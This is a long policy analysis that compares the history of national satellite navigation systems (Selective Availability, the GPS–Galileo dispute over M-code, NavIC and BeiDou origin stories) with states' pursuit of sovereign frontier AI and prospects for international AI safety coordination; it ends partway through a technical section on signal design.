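# Parallel national systems and AI safety coordination: what satellite navigation suggests

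## How satellite navigation works, and what it means to duplicate frontier AI

Satellite navigation works out a position on Earth from timed radio signals sent by satellites. A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a full set of these satellites, together with the clocks and ground stations that support them. Four exist: GPS (United States), GLONASS (Russia), Galileo (European Union) and BeiDou (China). GPS is free to use, but other governments paid for their own systems because they did not want to depend on a signal that the United States controlled and, until May 2000, deliberately degraded for civilians. The systems later came to work together, so a civilian receiver can now use satellites from several at once and get a better position than it would from any one system.

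Governments now give similar reasons for wanting their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their argument gained force in June 2026, when the US government blocked access to a leading American model. Could states with parallel AI systems still act together on safety, as states with parallel satellite systems did on signals? The answer depends partly on what the satellite operators had to agree on, which involved some fairly simple arithmetic about clocks and a harder argument about jamming. It also depends on what a state would be duplicating, since frontier AI, unlike a satellite constellation, isn't a single object.

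### From timed signals to a position

Every navigation satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time, along with data a receiver can use to compute the satellite's position. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With distances to three satellites, it can solve three equations for its three coordinates, such as latitude, longitude and height.

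Leick's *How do GPS devices work?* starts from that simple case and then adds a complication, the receiver's cheap clock. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a clock that is wrong by one microsecond puts each distance out by 300 metres. Because the receiver times all the signals with the same clock, the error shifts every distance by the same amount. The error is therefore a single fourth unknown, and a fourth satellite supplies the equation needed to solve for it. According to Penn State's *The Navigation Solution*, this is why an ordinary quartz oscillator is good enough for a receiver.

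In simplified symbols, the equation that Sanz Subirana, Juan Zornoza and Hernández-Pajares (2011), in *Code Based Positioning (SPS)*, give for each satellite is:

dᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·b

The left side, dᵢ, is the measured distance to satellite i, after corrections for the satellite's own clock and for delays in the atmosphere. The satellite is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), and c is the speed of light. The unknowns are the receiver's coordinates x, y and z and its clock error b. Because of the square root, the receiver can't solve the equations directly. It starts from a guessed position, replaces each equation with a straight-line approximation near the guess, solves the approximations, and repeats the process from the improved position. A few rounds are usually enough, even when the first guess is the centre of the Earth. When more than four satellites are in view, the receiver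 has more equations than unknowns and uses least squares to find the position that fits them best.

### Adding a second system

Suppose the receiver can also pick up Galileo. A control centre at Fucino in Italy generates Galileo's time from an average of atomic clocks, while the GPS ground segment computes GPS time separately. Both stay close to UTC, the world's reference time, but they don't quite match. The European Space Agency's *Galileo and GPS 'synchronise watches'* (2013) reported that the gap was around 50 nanoseconds or less, and light travels 15 metres in 50 nanoseconds. For a Galileo satellite, the last term of the equation therefore becomes c·(b + g), where g, the offset between the two system clocks, is a fifth unknown.

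Take an offset of 10 nanoseconds. A receiver that ignores it will place every Galileo satellite 3 metres too near or too far, relative to the GPS ones. (The error in the final position may be larger or smaller than 3 metres, depending on where the satellites stand in the sky.)

One remedy is to solve for g along with the other four unknowns, which takes a fifth satellite. On a street where tall buildings hide all but three GPS satellites and two Galileo ones, GPS alone gives three equations for four unknowns and Galileo alone gives two, so neither can fix a position. Together they give five equations for five unknowns, which is just enough. If a building then blocks one of the Galileo satellites, the other's signal is needed just to determine g, and the receiver is no better off than with its three GPS satellites.

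The other remedy is for the operators to measure g themselves and broadcast it. The receiver then has four unknowns instead of five, so any four satellites from the two systems are enough. On the street where it sees three satellites from one system and two from the other, it has one more than it needs.

Broadcasting the offset requires the operators to cooperate. The US Naval Observatory and the Galileo project agreed on preliminary methods in 2003, and in 2004 the two sides agreed to develop and broadcast the message jointly. In *Timing Calibration of a GPS/Galileo Combined Receiver*, Fonville, Powers and colleagues give the target as reducing an error of up to about 50 nanoseconds (15 metres) to below 5 nanoseconds (1.5 metres). Galileo began sending the offset in 2013, with only four satellites in orbit. Engineers continued to debate how much receivers should rely on it. One view at a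 June 2019 workshop was that a receiver should use the broadcast value only when it sees too few satellites to calculate its own. Results from that September favoured using the broadcast value for most users, especially those with smartphones, according to slides on the website of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). The European GNSS Service Centre still covered the broadcast offset in its performance reports for early 2026.

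Each side kept control of its own clock, but the two had to share a running estimate of the difference between the clocks and a way of measuring it.

### Compatibility, interoperability and jamming

Operators call this kind of combined use interoperability. In 2008 the world's providers, including China and Russia, agreed on a definition, which appears in UNOOSA's *International Committee on Global Navigation Satellite Systems (ICG)* alongside one for compatibility. Systems are interoperable if combining them gives a user a better result than the open signals of one alone. They are compatible if they can operate, separately or together, without unacceptable interference or other harm to any of them. The providers made compatibility the minimum for all signals and wanted open signals to be interoperable as far as possible.

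Compatibility matters because each new system adds radio noise for users of all the others. The European Commission's slides *European GNSS Compatibility and Interoperability* work through a case in which four global systems send the same type of civilian signal in the same band. The total noise at the receiver is about seven times the thermal noise alone. Most of the increase comes from Compass (now called BeiDou), because its signal in this example has four times the received power of the others.

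Interference can also be deliberate. Jamming drowns out a navigation signal with other transmissions, so the receiver loses it. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals, so the receiver computes a false position or time. *UN agencies warn of satellite navigation jamming and spoofing*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, and *ACI Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices*, on the site of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, give roughly these definitions. However, the ITU limits jamming to unauthorised transmissions, while the airport document counts anything that blocks the receiver, including solar flares. Spoofing is in some ways worse for a pilot, since its effects can persist after the false signal has stopped, according to the FAA guide reprinted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

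Armies also jam satellite navigation, because an open signal serves anyone with a receiver, including the enemy's artillery. *Memorandum on Space Policy Directive 7* (2021), the US policy on satellite navigation, lists enemy forces and terrorist groups among the possible users. It directs the government to get better at denying them the service without unduly disrupting civilian use outside the area of operations. Switching off the civilian signal worldwide would cause that disruption. Local jamming can avoid it, but only if the jamming side has a second signal that its own jammers don't affect.

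M-code is the encrypted military signal of modernised GPS. Barker, Betz and colleagues, who designed it, write in *Overview of the GPS M Code Signal* that they had to fit it into the bands GPS already used because radio spectrum was scarce. The older civilian signal is at the centre of the band, while M-code has no power at the exact centre and most of its power in two lobes about 10 megahertz to either side. This gap in frequency, called spectral separation, lets US forces jam the civilian signals without noticeably degrading their own, according to GPS World's *New military code about to board 700 platforms*.

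It also explains why some governments give compatibility a second meaning. If another state puts a signal on top of M-code, American forces cannot jam that signal without jamming M-code too. Under the US policy, a foreign system is therefore compatible only if it also leaves American and allied "navigation warfare" unharmed. The European Commission likewise included national security in its definition, and took this to mean spectral separation between the Public Regulated Service (PRS), Galileo's encrypted signal for governments, and all other signals. The 2008 definition is weaker. It includes respect for spectral separation but allows that some overlap may be unavoidable, in which case the providers concerned are to negotiate.

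Two governments can thus agree about civilian receivers and still disagree about the use of the same spectrum in wartime. American policy also treats the two issues differently, seeking compatibility with every foreign system but encouraging interoperability with "likeminded nations".

### What a state duplicates when it duplicates AI

A state that duplicates GPS has to build nearly the whole system of satellites, clocks and ground control. With frontier AI, a state can build one part and keep importing the rest. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, uses a common picture of AI as a five-layer cake. From bottom to top, the layers are energy; chips, the processors on which developers train and run models; infrastructure, chiefly data centres and the networks that connect them; models; and applications. CSET adds several things that the picture leaves out, including talent,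 capital and security.

The United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to CSET, which leaves 10% for everyone else. Most national efforts therefore combine domestic and foreign technology. India, for example, has its own language models but relies on American companies for much of its cloud computing. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and argues that policymakers too often talk as if a country must be either wholly self-sufficient or wholly open. This affects safety coordination because a government with its own model on foreign chips can decide how to test that model, and perhaps whether to let foreigners test it, but has much less say over whether it can keep buying the hardware.

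Sovereign AI, the usual name for what these governments want, covers a wide range of ambitions. The most ambitious is full independence, in which a state controls every layer and no other government could stop it from building or running its AI. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, most observers regard full independence as unfeasible, and governments seem to want assured access instead. This means arrangements that guarantee them foreign models and hardware, with enough capacity at home to fall back on if the guarantee fails. The fallback need not be at the frontier, because a "good enough" model will serve for many purposes, but governments often haven't worked out which of their uses need a frontier model.

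The 2021 US policy on GPS promises continuous worldwide access, free of direct user fees, but it also orders the government to improve its means of denying GPS to hostile users. The United States decides who counts as hostile, so a foreign government that relies on the promise has to trust its judgement. A government with its own constellation would still have a signal if the United States denied it GPS. Stanford FSI reports that many do not currently regard the United States as a credible long-term partner on AI, and without trust an assurance counts for less than having something the other side needs.

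### Four levels of safety coordination

Safety coordination is joint action by states to reduce the risks of AI, chiefly misuse (for example, for cyberattacks or biological weapons), accidents, and the loss of human control over AI systems. These risks have not been central to the sovereignty debate so far. Stanford FSI found that many middle powers and emerging economies see them as remote and worry more about dependence and market concentration. A government may therefore strongly want its own AI without yet having a view on what it would coordinate with other states to do.

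Joint action can also mean very different degrees of commitment, which this report groups into four levels. The grouping is informal, and satellite navigation has a counterpart for each level.

The least demanding form of coordination is exchanging information. One government tells another about an accident or a dangerous capability it has found in a model, and neither commits to act on it. In satellite navigation, the United States publishes the technical details anyone needs to build a GPS receiver, and three UN agencies have asked states to report harmful interference.

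Common tests go a step further, because the parties have to measure the same thing in the same way, which can be surprisingly difficult. In September 2012 the US Naval Observatory and ESA jointly calibrated their receivers for the clock offset on one signal simulator in the Netherlands. When Fonville and colleagues later repeated part of the exercise on a second simulator, one receiver's reading for the difference between GPS and Galileo signals changed from minus 0.7 to plus 0.7 nanoseconds. That discrepancy is equivalent to about 40 centimetres of distance, even though the two agencies were friendly and had atomic clocks and a shared definition of the second. AI safety has no unit of measurement nearly as settled, so governments that compare test results will need to know how far their methods differ before they can conclude much from the comparison.

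Common standards are agreements between governments on what systems or their makers should do, such as which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. The satellite providers agreed that their coordinate frames and system clocks should follow existing international standards as far as practical. GPS and Galileo also share two civilian frequencies, which makes it easier to build one receiver for both.

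Under mutual limits, the most demanding form of coordination, each state accepts a restriction on its own conduct in return for the same restriction on others. The ITU's constitution already obliges its members to run their radio stations without causing harmful interference to other members' services, and the European Commission's slides on signal noise point to agreed caps on how much any system may raise the noise for others. For AI, a mutual limit might be a ceiling on the scale of training, or a promise not to deploy certain kinds of system. Accepting a ceiling on frontier AI would be a much greater sacrifice than turning down a satellite signal, which reduces performance a little, because the state would give up some of the capability it built its own AI to gain.

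## Selective Availability and the decision to build rivals to GPS

The US Air Force began developing GPS in the early 1970s so that American forces could find their position. The satellites broadcast a precise service, which the Pentagon reserved for its own forces, allies and a few other authorised users, and a coarser one that anyone could receive. The coarser service was more accurate than the Pentagon had expected, and an enemy might guide weapons with it, so on 25 March 1990 the Pentagon began to degrade it under a policy called Selective Availability. The policy lasted ten years, and some people in Washington eventually worried that it was giving other governments a reason to build their own satellites.

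### How the degradation worked, and how users got round it

Each satellite broadcast a slightly false time and slightly false data about its orbit. The time errors differed between satellites, so a receiver couldn't solve for them as it does for its own clock error, and they carried over into the computed position. They also varied in a way that kept users from averaging them out quickly. Authorised users could remove them, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, US government notes on the decision to end the practice.

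At the normal setting, a civilian receiver was within about 100 metres of its true position 95% of the time, and the Pentagon could make the error larger. Officials predicted 20 metres once the degradation stopped, according to *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability*. Measurements at a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, came out better on both counts. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a day of positions from just before the switch-off with a day from just after it, and the circle holding 95% of them shrank from a radius of 45.0 metres to 6.3 metres. (The station had a two-frequency receiver, which can correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. An ordinary handset would have done somewhat worse.)

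By then many users no longer relied on the raw signal. They used differential GPS, which compares the signal with a known position. For example, a reference station at a precisely surveyed spot on a harbour wall can calculate its true distance to each satellite. If one satellite's signal gives a distance 40 metres too long, the station broadcasts a correction of minus 40 metres for that satellite, and a nearby ship applies it to its own measurement. The ship receives the same false time as the station, so the correction removes most of the error. Differential GPS gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres, which was better than the civilian signal alone would have given without degradation.

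Selective Availability made correcting GPS errors more awkward, because a correction becomes outdated as the error changes. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) calculates how long a correction would last without the degradation. A satellite's clock drifts by about 5 parts in 10¹³, so the error in distance grows by (3 × 10⁸) × (5 × 10⁻¹³) = 0.00015 metres per second and takes about 22 minutes to reach 20 centimetres. With the degradation on, stations had to send corrections fast enough to keep up with the artificial clock error, which took up radio capacity that the FAA could have used for safety information.

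Pentagon representatives still defended the practice, arguing that an adversary was more likely to use the plain civilian signal than differential corrections, which take more skill, and that American forces could jam or destroy a local differential station. The council's experts thought that anyone capable of operating GPS-guided weapons could also run a differential station and make it hard to find. An adversary could also use GLONASS, whose open signal was about as accurate as undegraded GPS, so a rival system was already weakening the American restriction before Washington decided to lift it.

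The Pentagon also turned Selective Availability off during military operations. Many American soldiers in the Gulf War carried civilian receivers, so commanders set the degradation to zero from September 1990 until July 1991. They did the same for the operation in Haiti in 1994 and 1995.

### The 1995 warning and the switch-off in 2000

Congress asked for a study of the future of GPS, and two expert groups, one chaired by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, delivered it in May 1995. Their joint summary, the National Academy of Public Administration and National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995), treats GPS as a natural monopoly, meaning that one provider is more efficient than several. The chairmen preferred general acceptance of GPS to a patchwork of competing systems, and thought the main obstacle was political. Foreign governments were uneasy about American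 military control of the system and about the political leverage and economic benefits it gave the United States.

Schlesinger and his co-chair, Laurence Adams, wrote that GPS would suffer if foreigners saw the American approach as "chauvinistic or mercantilistic". Selective Availability added to this problem, since it was hard to trust a promise of indefinite service from a government that reserved the right to degrade the signal. Schlesinger's panel wanted the degradation set to zero immediately and deactivated after three years, and it wanted a forum where other countries could raise their concerns. It hoped these steps would delay "the day when competing satellite navigation systems are circling overhead". The National Research Council was more cautious, saying only that ending the degradation could "potentially forestall" rivals.

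President Clinton accepted the aim but allowed much more time. In a March 1996 directive, summarised in the White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), he said the government intended to end Selective Availability within a decade, with annual presidential reviews from 2000. He also committed the government to promoting GPS as an international standard and told the Pentagon to find other ways to prevent hostile use.

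The United States ended Selective Availability six years before the deadline. Clinton (2000), in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, cited the benefits to transport, science and commerce, and threat assessments that predicted minimal harm to national security. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defence, told reporters that the timing had depended on whether American forces could deny GPS to an adversary in a limited area. A test around February 2000 finally convinced the Pentagon that they could. When a reporter asked about commercial pressure from foreign systems, James Baker, who ran the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, replied that they were "not really a driver".

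Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, disagrees. He says the decision owed a good deal to the fear that Selective Availability encouraged other nations to build their own systems, and that the prospect of Galileo helped bring the decision forward. Lewis doesn't quote a document from 2000 to show this, but the 1995 reports show that the fear existed in Washington five years earlier. The two accounts may be compatible. Worry about rivals helps to explain why Clinton promised in 1996 to end the practice, while the new ability to jam GPS locally explains why he could do it in 2000. Officials announcing the decision also had little reason to credit a European project.

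### Ending it stopped no one

No known rival to GPS was abandoned after the United States ended Selective Availability in 2000. GLONASS was already in orbit, the Europeans went ahead with Galileo, and China completed BeiDou in June 2020. India approved its own regional system in 2006, and by 2021 South Korea was discussing a Korean Positioning System with the United States. Some other government may have quietly dropped the idea, since a decision not to build leaves little record, but nothing here suggests that one did. Lewis concluded in 2004 that a policy of forestalling foreign programmes "does not work". In his view, Washington had underestimated how much other governments wanted their own space programmes, both for national pride and to avoid an American monopoly.

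May 2000 wasn't a clean test of the fear, though, because Clinton also announced, in the same statement that ended the degradation, that the United States could now deny GPS region by region. A government that could imagine fighting the United States, or fighting a war the United States opposed, would still have had reason to worry.

The satellites also kept Selective Availability. The Air Force planned to include it in the next generation, GPS III, and in 2007 an advisory board, again under Schlesinger, warned that this bred international mistrust, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation* reported. That September the government decided to buy GPS III without it. By then the United States had given up a crude tool that it could already replace with a better one. The American military still controlled GPS, and Schlesinger's panel had called distrust of that control the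 most important factor in any decision to build a competitor.

### GLONASS and QZSS

Fear of losing GPS explains little about why the Soviet Union and Japan built their own systems. CAPS (2021), an Indian air-power think tank, puts the Soviet Union among the states that did so because the United States could degrade or deny the signal. But the Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS satellite in 1982, more than seven years before the United States began degrading the signal under Selective Availability. Soviet commanders could hardly have planned to fight the United States with an American military signal anyway, however accurate or freely available it was. Military parity is the simpler explanation, since the Soviet military ran GLONASS and the system was to have 24 satellites, the same number as GPS. This is an inference, and Soviet planning papers would be better evidence.

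Japan, by contrast, developed its system with American agreement. In 1998 the leaders of the two countries signed a joint statement on cooperation in the use of GPS, though it didn't establish a Japanese constellation. *U.S. Cooperation Efforts*, an official American page, dates cooperation on the Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS) to 2002 and describes QZSS as a regional system designed to complement GPS over East Asia. Its orbits keep a satellite high above Japan for long periods, which helps receivers among tall buildings. A joint announcement in 2008 mentioned QZSS sites in Hawaii and Guam. Japan would have been unlikely to put part of its system on American soil if it had seriously expected the United States to cut it off. But Lewis includes Japan among the governments that wanted national satellite capabilities, so pride may have played some part.

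### Did the United States deny GPS to China in 1996?

In March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into the sea near the island. The claim that the United States interfered with them comes from an unnamed retired senior Chinese military official quoted in Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a 2009 article in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post. The official said that the first of three missiles hit its target and that "we lost track of the second and the third", and blamed the loss on the denial of GPS. The official said this humiliation prompted China to build its own system.

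One anonymous person's account, given 13 years later, is weak evidence, and the article has other problems. It links the crisis to a proposal for "state-to-state" relations that Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, did not make until 1999. It also says China fired all three missiles towards the same stretch of sea near Keelung, but *China's Missile Diplomacy* (Fisher, 1996), written four days after the launch, reported that China fired them into two areas.

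The claim is also technically doubtful. Selective Availability worked only worldwide, according to *Selective Availability*, the US government's page of questions and answers. If the Pentagon had turned it up to spoil a Chinese test, civilian users everywhere would have lost accuracy at once. Local jamming is harder to rule out, because Money said in 2000 that tests of regional denial had been going on for several years. But the Pentagon wasn't satisfied with the results until February of that year. Losing track of a missile also doesn't mean that the missile went off course, and there are more ordinary explanations for both.

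Later accounts vary in certainty. The South China Morning Post's *Was China’s military modernisation driven by its ‘humiliation’ in 1996?*, from 2021, mentions only "suggestions" that the US military caused the failure. RNT Foundation's *GPS & China’s “Unforgettable Humiliation”* attributes the accusation to China, though it came from one retired official.

China began work on the first, regional version of BeiDou in 1994, so the crisis can't have started the programme, but it could have strengthened the case for the much larger system that followed. Chan reports that Chinese officers had said on various occasions that Washington could cut off GPS, which they could believe whether or not it had ever done so.

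### Did it deny GPS to India in 1999?

The story about India concerns the Kargil war of mid-1999, when Indian forces fought to remove Pakistani troops from mountain positions in Kashmir. In the usual account, the Indian military asked the United States for GPS data on the area and was refused. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a Times of India article of 5 April 2014 as its source. That article appeared almost 15 years after the war and one day after India launched the second satellite of its own system (The Space Review dates the launch to 4 April). A blog post from the same month, *kargil war mother of gps* (2014), contains the wording that became standard, and Early Times, an Indian newspaper, repeats one sentence of it almost exactly.

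ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India's answer to GPS* says that India asked for GPS data on enemy locations, but GPS doesn't hold such data. Its satellites broadcast to everyone, and a receiver in Kargil could work out its own position without anyone's permission. Indian pilots used receivers this way during the war. Lambeth (2012), in *Airpower at 18,000'*, a study of the Indian Air Force in the war, describes MiG-21 pilots using stopwatches and GPS receivers in the cockpit to bomb at night, in a passage that the website Canary Trap quotes. Early Times mentions the pilots' hand-held sets a few lines before it repeats the claim that India was denied GPS data.

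Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for an Indian defence institute, wrote that there was no publicly available official information about a denial, only a few references in the media. Washington may have refused something else, such as access to the precise military service, maps or satellite images, and journalists may have later shortened this to "GPS data", though this is a guess. India certainly received the same degraded signal as every other civilian user in 1999, and an error of 100 metres matters a great deal to soldiers on a narrow ridge.

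The Indian government approved its own system, now called NavIC, in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war, so if the war led to the system, it did so slowly. There is good evidence, though, that officials in both India and China feared being denied GPS. C3S, an Indian think tank, quotes S. Ramakrishnan, the director of one of India's main space centres, saying that some countries can deny the service in a conflict and that this is a form of arm-twisting. The evidence for the incident that supposedly caused this fear is poor in both cases.

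### Four motives, and what could have satisfied them

Fear of denial is only one of the reasons these states built their own systems, and it is easy to confuse with military need. A state that fears denial worries about losing a signal it already uses, while a state with a military need wants something the open signal never offered, such as an encrypted service for its own weapons. Better American assurances might in principle have eased the fear, but they would not have helped with the military need unless Washington also shared its precise service, which it was not going to do with China. China's programme seems to combine the two motives, while GLONASS looks mostly like a response to military need.

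Prestige is harder to measure, but it was clearly a motive in India. Carnegie Endowment (2016) linked NavIC to India's wish to provide security for its region, as well as to disaster relief and farming. The prime minister also invited neighbouring countries to use the system, an offer India could not have made by relying on GPS, however reliable the free American signal was.

The industrial motive grew with the market. Schlesinger's panel expected worldwide sales of GPS products and services to rise from about $2 billion in 1995 to $31 billion in 2005, with 55% of them outside the United States. Foreign governments could see that American companies were well placed to win the business. But a national constellation doesn't create a market by itself. When India told phone manufacturers to support NavIC in 2022, they objected that it would raise their costs.

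NavIC is also the case with the clearest public costs. The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network* puts the cost at $210 million at approval in 2006 and $527.9 million by 2014. The later figure is roughly what the United States spent on GPS in 2000, but NavIC covers only India and a surrounding belt of about 1,500 kilometres, and it has been unreliable. The first satellites carried European atomic clocks, several of which failed, and India then began to make its own. By July 2026 only three usable satellites were left, one fewer than a receiver needs. The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India’s national security and defence preparedness?* (2026) noted that Indian forces could still operate with receivers that pick up foreign signals, but NavIC was supposed to end that dependence. A fourth satellite restored the service on 3 December 2026, according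 to IANS's *Dr Jitendra Singh lauds ISRO operationalising NVS-03; NavIC regains position* (2026).

### A lesson for controls on frontier AI?

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government for tools to slow automated AI development. Porteous and Kaplan (2026) use Selective Availability to judge what such controls could achieve in *GPS and the Limits of Control*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare. They argue that Selective Availability ended because American innovation moved faster than policy.

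Their evidence includes a 1994 analysis that put the market for GPS receivers and systems over the following decade at $42 billion with Selective Availability and $64 billion without it. Engineers also kept finding ways around the degradation, and in 1995 the FAA awarded a $475 million contract for a differential network to remove errors that another part of the government was introducing. Porteous and Kaplan add that the Pentagon had a political motive. It wanted money for M-code while defence budgets were flat or shrinking, and tying the request to the popular civilian service helped justify the expense.

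"Parallel national systems and AI safety coordination" argues that Selective Availability bought time until the military had local jamming and a better signal of its own, and does not regard it as a failure. The paper compares it with the safeguards on current AI models, which also reduce performance in certain areas and leave the underlying capability in place. Its example is Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which passes some questions about biology and hacking to a weaker model. The paper expects such broad limits to become less effective over time, as Selective Availability's false clock signals did. For the long term it favours targeted denial, in which companies check who their customers are, monitor use and refuse service to identified actors.

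Porteous and Kaplan concede that the analogy is imperfect. The US government built GPS and could control it from one office, whereas more than a dozen AI developers are near the frontier, and their models improve almost every month. They also mention the sudden export controls on Fable in June 2026. These left other companies unaffected, and Washington lifted them after 19 days.

Some of the history is shakier than Porteous and Kaplan allow. They describe soldiers in the Gulf War relying on civilian receivers that Selective Availability had made less accurate, but the official talking points show that the Pentagon had set the degradation to zero months before the fighting and kept it there until July 1991. The claim that the restriction gained useful time also conflicts with the judgement of Schlesinger's panel, which called the restriction a "mental crutch" that had slowed work on jamming.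 Porteous and Kaplan also count companies, military engineers and Pentagon budget politics as forms of American innovation, a definition so wide that it is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted against their thesis.

The technical comparison is also loose. Differential GPS worked because a station at a known position could measure the error and broadcast it to everyone nearby. Someone whose question an AI model refuses has no such reference point for recovering the missing answer. People do get around AI safeguards by other means, but the history of GPS is little help in predicting how long those safeguards will last.

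A larger gap is that Porteous and Kaplan never mention GLONASS, Galileo or BeiDou. Targeted denial appeals to the government that chooses the targets, but foreign governments have to consider that they could be among them. In May 2000, the United States stopped degrading everyone's signal and announced that it could now cut off particular regions instead. Foreign governments went on building their own satellites. Customer checks and refusals by American AI companies could have a similar effect, because a state that expects to be denied access has a reason to build its own model.

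## Galileo and GPS: from dispute to the 2004 agreement

The European Commission proposed Galileo in February 1999, while the United States was still degrading the civilian GPS signal. Most of the governments that would pay for it were American allies, and they weren't reacting to a wartime incident like the ones that supposedly prompted China and India to build their own systems. American officials disliked the project for several reasons, the most serious being that one of its signals would overlap M-code, the new American military signal. After nearly four years of talks, the two sides signed an agreement in June 2004 that accepted two separate systems, gave them a common civilian signal, and moved Galileo's signals far enough from M-code that an army using M-code could jam Galileo without losing its own signal.

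### Why Europe did not want to rely on GPS

Beidleman (2006), a US Air Force officer, writes in *GPS versus Galileo* that Europeans had originally hoped to share in an international civilian system under the United Nations. The United States would not give up control of GPS and had no interest in running a second system, so the idea stalled. In 1999 the European Commission planned a system that its *Proposal for a Decision of the Council* (2004) later described as "independent but fully interoperable" with GPS. Europeans would be able to use GPS without depending on it.

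Some of Europe's reasons for wanting its own system were practical. The United States gave civilian users of GPS no guarantee of service. In 2000, faulty satellites left parts of Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without a navigation signal for 18 minutes, and Canadian researchers reported an aircraft that lost it for more than 80 minutes without warning. A Commission spokesman, Gilles Gantelet, compared relying on GPS to borrowing a parent's car, saying "there will come a day when it's not available". European governments wanted to use satellite navigation for air traffic, road tolls and fisheries. Some had laws that required them to regulate any navigation aid on which lives depended, but they had no authority over the US Air Force, which ran GPS.

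In the 1970s the United States had also refused to launch Symphonie, a European communications satellite, until the Europeans promised that it would not compete for commercial traffic with Intelsat, an organisation that American interests dominated. Beidleman says this drove Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. The episode, in which the American motive was commercial, is much better evidence that Washington might withhold a space service than the stories about the Taiwan Strait and Kargil.

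The French president, Jacques Chirac, made the political case most bluntly. According to Lewis, he warned that Europe would become an "American vassal" if it did not fund Galileo. In reports from the time, however, the warning was about underspending on space in general, although he did call Galileo strategic. Speaking on 18 December 2001 at the 40th anniversary of the French space agency, he complained that the United States spent six times as much public money on space as Europe did (Agence Europe 2001).

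European industry had a good deal to gain from Galileo. RFE/RL (2002) reported that European firms had about 15% of their home market for satellite navigation terminals and 5% of the world market, and that companies including Airbus and Thales promised Galileo would create more than 100,000 jobs. An information note of January 2002, reprinted as Times Higher Education's *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), records Commission officials' complaint that an American company was refusing to sell its cryptographic processors separately and would supply only complete receivers, at 10 to 50 times the price. According to the note, the Pentagon had replied that it could not intervene in industrial policy.

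The same note is less consistent about defence. It warns that without Galileo, Europe would lose its autonomy in defence over the next 20 to 30 years, but it also says that PRS, Galileo's encrypted government signal, would not be "a military or even quasi-military service". According to Beidleman, Britain wanted Galileo to stay civilian and saw no need for PRS, while France threatened to withdraw its support if PRS was dropped. In 2002 the French firm Thales gave a conference presentation on the market for military equipment based on PRS.

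### What Washington objected to

According to Lewis, there was no chance that the United States would ever have shut off GPS over Europe. Americans who shared his view could not believe Europe's stated motive, so they concluded that Europe wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. Their disbelief was sincere, but it was based on knowing their own intentions, which the Europeans had to take on trust.

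The United States also objected to the cost. During the Kosovo war of 1999, American commanders had discovered how little many European forces could do, and Washington wanted its allies to spend money on improving them. The allies were instead proposing to spend about 3.6 billion euros on Galileo, when they already received satellite navigation free from GPS.

American companies feared losing sales. A private operator was to run Galileo and recover its costs partly by selling services, and Lewis thought that an operator short of money might press the EU to make Galileo compulsory for uses such as commercial air traffic. Public statements by EU officials, quoted by Beidleman, supported this concern. The officials said that users could choose between the systems only for a transitional period, after which they would need Galileo-equipped receivers, and that Galileo chips would carry fees. Galileo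 was also attracting partners outside Europe, including India, Israel and China, and the Pentagon worried about who might gain access to PRS.

These objections mattered less than the one about M-code. On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote to the defence ministers of European NATO countries. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) quotes the copy addressed to the Belgian minister. Wolfowitz wrote that any Galileo service in M-code's spectrum would "significantly complicate" the task of keeping GPS available in a conflict while denying similar services to the enemy. He asked whether the EU intended to give Galileo military features, and urged the ministers to pass his concerns to their transport colleagues, who were due to discuss Galileo on 7 December.

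The transport ministers failed to agree at that meeting, and EU leaders put off the decision until March. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner responsible, complained of American pressure. The letter's effect is hard to judge, because Britain, Germany and the Netherlands already doubted that Galileo could pay for itself, as The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reported. Lewis thinks the tactic was poor anyway, because most European defence ministries lacked the influence over civilian departments that the Pentagon has in Washington. A Spanish newspaper revealed the letter on the day of Chirac's speech, which probably hurt the American effort. On 26 March 2002 the transport ministers released 450 million euros for Galileo's development.

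In its note, the Commission answered Wolfowitz with a legal argument. A world radio conference in Istanbul in 2000 had opened more frequencies to satellite navigation, and no state owned them. Galileo could use the same ones as the American military signal as long as it did not disturb that signal, and European engineers were confident that it would not. But Wolfowitz was mainly concerned about deliberate jamming, and Commission officials conceded that shared frequencies would make this a problem. They argued that nobody would need to jam PRS, since Europe would encrypt it and approve every user.

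### The arithmetic of jamming

The dispute was about where in the frequency band each signal has its power. A navigation signal carries a code, a long string of plus and minus ones called chips. In a binary offset carrier (BOC) signal, the satellite multiplies the code by a square wave, called the subcarrier, that is at least as fast as the code. This moves power from the centre of the band into two main lobes, one on each side, offset from the centre by the subcarrier's frequency, as Inside GNSS's *Double Phase Estimator* explains.

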